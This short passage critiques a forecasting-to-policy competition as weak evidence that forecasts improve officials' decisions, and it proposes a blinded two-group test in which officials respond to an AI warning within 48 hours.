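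The competition suggests that people can turn a probability into choices that a minister could consider. It is much weaker evidence that officials would make better decisions. Entrants had about five weeks, while the organiser thought a real official might have 48 hours, and the judges graded the advice without seeing the results of following it. A better test would give two groups of officials the same AI warning and 48 hours to respond, but give forecasts to only one group. Judges who didn't know which group had the forecasts would then compare their decisions.
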